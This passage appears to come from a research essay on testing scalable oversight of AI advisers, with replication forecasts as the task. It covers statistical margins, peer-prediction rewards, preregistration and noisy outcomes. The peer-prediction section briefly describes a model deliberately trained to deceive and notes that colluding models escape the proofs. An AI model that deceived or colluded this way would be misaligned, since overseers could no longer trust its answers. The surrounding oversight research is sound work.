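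Giving every arm the same claims helps a great deal. Some claims are easy and some are nearly hopeless, and if the arms get different ones, one arm may be lucky. When both arms judge the same claims, most of this luck cancels out, and only the claims on which they disagree affect the comparison. Let *b* be the share of claims that only the aided judges get right, and *c* the share that only the unaided judges get right. The margin is then

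1.96 × √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*)

If the arms disagree on 20% of the claims, a 7-point lead means that *b* is 13.5% and *c* is 6.5%.

| 95% margin on the difference | 37 claims | 400 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Different claims in each arm | 21 points | 6.4 points |
| Same claims, arms disagree on 20% | 14 points | 4.3 points |

If all arms used the same 400 claims, the experiment would detect a true 7-point advantage about 89% of the time, and about 310 claims would be enough to detect it 80% of the time. This benefit of sharing claims shrinks as the arms disagree more often, and disappears when they disagree on about 43% of claims, the rate expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Without sharing, four arms with 400 claims each would need 1,600 replications, nearly six times SCORE's total.

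These margins apply only if the judgements are independent. If one person judges 50 claims, her general optimism affects all 50, so the experiment needs many people who each judge a few. No one should judge the same claim both with and without the adviser. Collecting forecasts on thousands of extra claims narrows the margins only if someone replicates those claims.

### Trials on unpublished results

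The closest precedent is an experiment by Chakravorti and colleagues that compared markets of people, markets of bots and mixed markets. It had 97 human participants, but only 15 claims were traded in all three kinds of market. Even if two of the markets disagreed on only a fifth of those claims, a 7-point difference between them would have a margin of error of about 22 points. The bots also traded against people instead of advising them, so nobody had to decide whether to accept a bot's argument.

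The Center for Open Science is working with three universities on a larger comparison. AI agents will assess a full sample of papers and teams of experts will assess some of them, without knowing which studies other researchers are retesting. The plan already includes the AI-alone and expert arms, so adding non-experts who question the AI agents would turn it into a test of oversight.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked models to predict the results of experiments in AI itself. Given descriptions of two research ideas, a model had to choose which would do better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right close to 50% of the time, but after further training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for searching papers, it got 77% of 1,585 newer pairs right. On 45 pairs about language models, this system got 64.4% right and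 a majority vote of five experts got 48.9%. That is a difference of only seven pairs, so how much better the system is than experts is very uncertain. On a set of 35 ideas whose results had never been public, it scored 63.6%.

People may be useful supervisors even when they predict no better than a model, provided they know which predictions to trust. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) had models and experts predict the results of 405 recently published experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models got between 14% and 26% right, and experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they thought nobody could predict to about 80% on those they thought most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% however predictable they rated the result. These models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge predictability better. Experimenters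 could also use expert ratings like these to drop questions nobody could answer before a test begins, since no method of supervision can help with those.

### Scoring claims that nobody replicates

*Peer prediction* is a way to score answers without knowing the truth, by how much they help to predict other people's answers. The slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* explain the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? Most people say three, but the answer is four. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three, while someone who says three is unlikely to guess that anyone will say four. (A US college entrance exam used the same puzzle in 1982, and the person who set it got the answer wrong.)

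*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this to language models. A separate model, which can be small and weak, estimates the probability of model B's answer before and after seeing model A's. Model A's reward is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward is 0.47, and if it falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the reward is -0.22.

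Qiu and colleagues cite a proof that if everyone starts from the same background beliefs, no model gains by lying while the others are honest, and no other stable pattern of behaviour gives a higher reward. They prove an approximate version for large, varied groups whose beliefs differ. In one experiment, they used these rewards to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained to deceive. It recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the model that calculated the rewards had only 135 million parameters.

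The proofs don't cover models that collude, and shared mistakes are a problem, just as they are for surrogate scoring. As a check, the experimenters could use peer prediction to score judges on thousands of claims, then see whether the judges with the highest scores also have the best Brier scores on the 400 claims that teams replicate.

### Registering the analysis before the model exists

Experimenters can't adjust a test until the accuracy scores look good if the outcomes are still unknown, but they could still skew other results. For example, if they used a language model to classify conversations by how much people deferred to the adviser, they could reword the model's instructions until the pattern they hoped for appeared.

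In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers register their whole analysis and a list of eligible model families, then run the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Researchers can't tune their instructions to a model that doesn't exist yet.

Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks in which there was no effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. In the other, the models compared the calories in two consecutive days of food diaries. The researchers tested 11 combinations of instructions and settings on 20 models, looking for any that produced a false effect. The false effect did not appear in the next model in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. In a preregistered run, it did not appear in 6 of 7 cases.

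Chance explains much of this. In the food task, a false effect meant choosing the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, and a model that guesses at random does that about 31% of the time. So even if the instructions made no difference, about 69% of false effects would vanish in the next model, close to the 73% observed. The protocol is still useful, because part of its purpose is to stop lucky results. The average wait for a new model was 14.5 days, which hardly matters when replications take months anyway.

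An oversight experiment could use the same rule to choose the AI model that serves as its adviser. If a way of questioning the adviser helps people only with the model researchers developed it on, testing it with the next model will probably reveal this.

### Slow, scarce and noisy answers

By the time 400 replications are finished, developers will have replaced the adviser's model, perhaps several times. The experimenters can add each new model for claims whose replications haven't started, but the accuracy results will always lag behind the newest models. The experimenters can measure deference and persuasion without waiting for outcomes. Experiments in AI research could also give faster answers, because the organisers can run the experiments themselves as soon as the forecasts are locked.

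AI agents might also make replications cheaper. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 claims from SCORE, with 3,128 separate checks on their work. The agents designed and ran analyses well but had trouble finding the new data that a replication needs. If similar AI systems both advised the judges and produced the ground truth, a mistake they shared would count as a correct answer. To catch such mistakes, human teams would have to repeat a random sample of the agents' replications.

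Noisy outcomes make real differences look smaller. If a replication gives the wrong verdict with probability *e*, whatever the judge predicted, a judge whose true accuracy is *a* will appear to have an accuracy of

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*

With *e* at 10%, 72% becomes 67.6% and 65% becomes 62%, so the 7-point difference shrinks to 5.6. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting it 80% of the time would take about 490 shared claims instead of 310. This noise affects every arm in the same way, so it makes the test less sensitive without favouring aided judges. Organisers can measure it by having two teams replicate a random subset of claims. Similarly, *TasteVal* (2026), which includes a test of how well models predict the scores of AI experiments, reran 24 experiments nine times each to estimate how much error no forecaster could avoid.

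Predicting a replication may also be too unlike the work that supervisors of AI systems will have to do. A forecaster reads one paper and gives one number, whereas a supervisor may need to find a hidden flaw in thousands of lines of code or in a long research report. Both have to weigh an adviser's arguments about evidence they can't fully check. Experimenters could make the tasks more alike by having AI systems write long analyses and asking people which conclusions will hold up when an independent team tests them. But some flaws, such as a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, don't change any result that a team could measure within a year. If a method didn't help people predict replications, that failure would need a good explanation before anyone relied on the method for longer work, but success would be only modest evidence that the method works on longer tasks.
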